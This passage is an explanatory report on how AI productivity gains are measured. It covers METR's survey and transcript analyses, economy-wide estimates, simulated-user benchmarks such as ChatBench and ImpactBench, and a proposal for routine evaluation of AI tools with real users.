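The range widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three gains in METR's example are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. In the extreme case, people do tasks they would never have bothered with before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers started building personal apps once Claude could write a working one in a single attempt. Each would have taken him months without AI, but he had never thought any of them worth the effort, so he doesn't consider himself massively more productive. The many new apps that few people use may also come from Cadillac tasks.

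METR also examined an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises output across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by pay, and that it cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. That would free about 9% of people's time and raise output by almost 10% if they kept the same mix of tasks. The estimate is higher because it assumes that people do more of the tasks that Claude speeds up, which makes the gain about 0.11 × ln(5), or 17% to 18%.

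METR thinks this is probably too high. The 80% comes from tasks that people brought to Claude, such as translating a particular paragraph, and the calculation applies it to everything in the same category of work. A translator probably gives Claude the paragraphs it handles best. The time savings are also estimates by a language model that read the conversations.

### What people report about themselves

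The easiest way to measure a gain is to ask people. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

METR expected the figure for speed to be higher because people use AI for tasks that take a long time by hand but aren't worth much. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. By the measure for new tasks, that person works 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters.

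Even the survey answers about value are probably too high. In METR's first coding trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

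Two of the questions were also roughly inverses of each other and should have produced about the same answer, but they did not. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because the employer receives most of the value of an employee's work.

Surveys are more useful for following a trend, since some errors may stay the same from year to year. The median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. But respondents gave all three figures at once, so the trend depends on their memory of 2025 and their expectations for 2027. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, and suggests also asking managers, who may judge an employee's output more soberly than the employee does.

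### Logs and simulated users

Logs avoid errors of memory but record only part of the work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates from seven staff members' Claude Code sessions that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people choose to use AI where it saves the most time.

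Records can sometimes replace a field trial if they cover every case, including those the AI would have skipped. Carvajal Janke and colleagues used an AI to build a model that predicts which vines will have red leaves, a possible sign of viral disease. Vineyard workers then checked the vines without seeing its predictions, so the researchers could use the finished records to simulate different search routes. If workers could check only 45% of the vines, a route that adapted to what they found would reach 85.8% of the newly affected ones, and adding the model's predictions would raise that to 94.1%. Most organizations can't do this because their records cover only the cases someone decided to check. The simulation also assumes that workers would follow the model's route.

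Simulated users are the fastest substitute, but they can be badly wrong, as the comparisons with real patients and customers showed. Training them on real conversations helps. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned exam questions into 7,336 conversations between people and chatbots. Training a simulated user on some of them made it better at predicting how well people would do on new questions, raising its correlation with the real results by more than 20 points. The new questions were of the same kind, so a company would still need some real conversations about its own product.

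Such tests are attractive mainly for their scale. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations to see whether they behaved in ways that experts consider good or bad for people. An AI judge scored the conversations and agreed with most of the human experts in 83.3% of the cases they checked. But the test scores the models' behavior and doesn't measure any effect on real people's lives. Simulations like these can help a developer choose which version of a product to put through a trial.

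### Proposals for a new standard

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* proposes making evaluation with users routine. It starts from 28 cases, such as flawed risk scores and fabricated legal citations, in which good test results hid poor results in use. These are selected failures, so they can't show how common the problem is.

Under the proposal, a company would first list the people a tool affects and their goals. It would then choose measures for each group, predict how the tool will change people's abilities, and follow them over time. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that scores 89% on a benchmark and finishes tickets 32% faster. Senior engineers benefit, while junior engineers and security reviewers end up worse off, a difference that would not show up in the average.

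Two parts of the proposal would improve an ordinary trial. Testing people without the AI weeks or months later would show whether they have learned from it or come to depend on it. Publishing the plan before the tool goes into use would stop anyone from choosing a more flattering measure afterward.

Other parts of the proposal are harder to carry out. Reporting results for each group requires many more participants. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect in everyone, it has only about a 24% chance of detecting an effect of the same size in a group that makes up a fifth of the participants. The proposal also defines a tool's usefulness as people's ability after using it minus their ability before. A junior engineer improves over a year with or without AI, so this measure can include gains from ordinary experience. The paper also allows a comparison with people's unaided ability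 at the same point in time, which is better, but a comparison with a randomly chosen group without the tool would be better still.

The most common objection to evaluating AI with users is the cost. The paper replies that patient harm and security breaches cost more, and it suggests saving time with simulated users if researchers first check them against data from real use. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because participants working without AI will take longer and longer compared with those using it.

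Some trials could still cost very little, because many organizations introduce new tools in stages anyway. If the American support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had randomly chosen which workers got the AI first, its rollout would have been a randomized trial.
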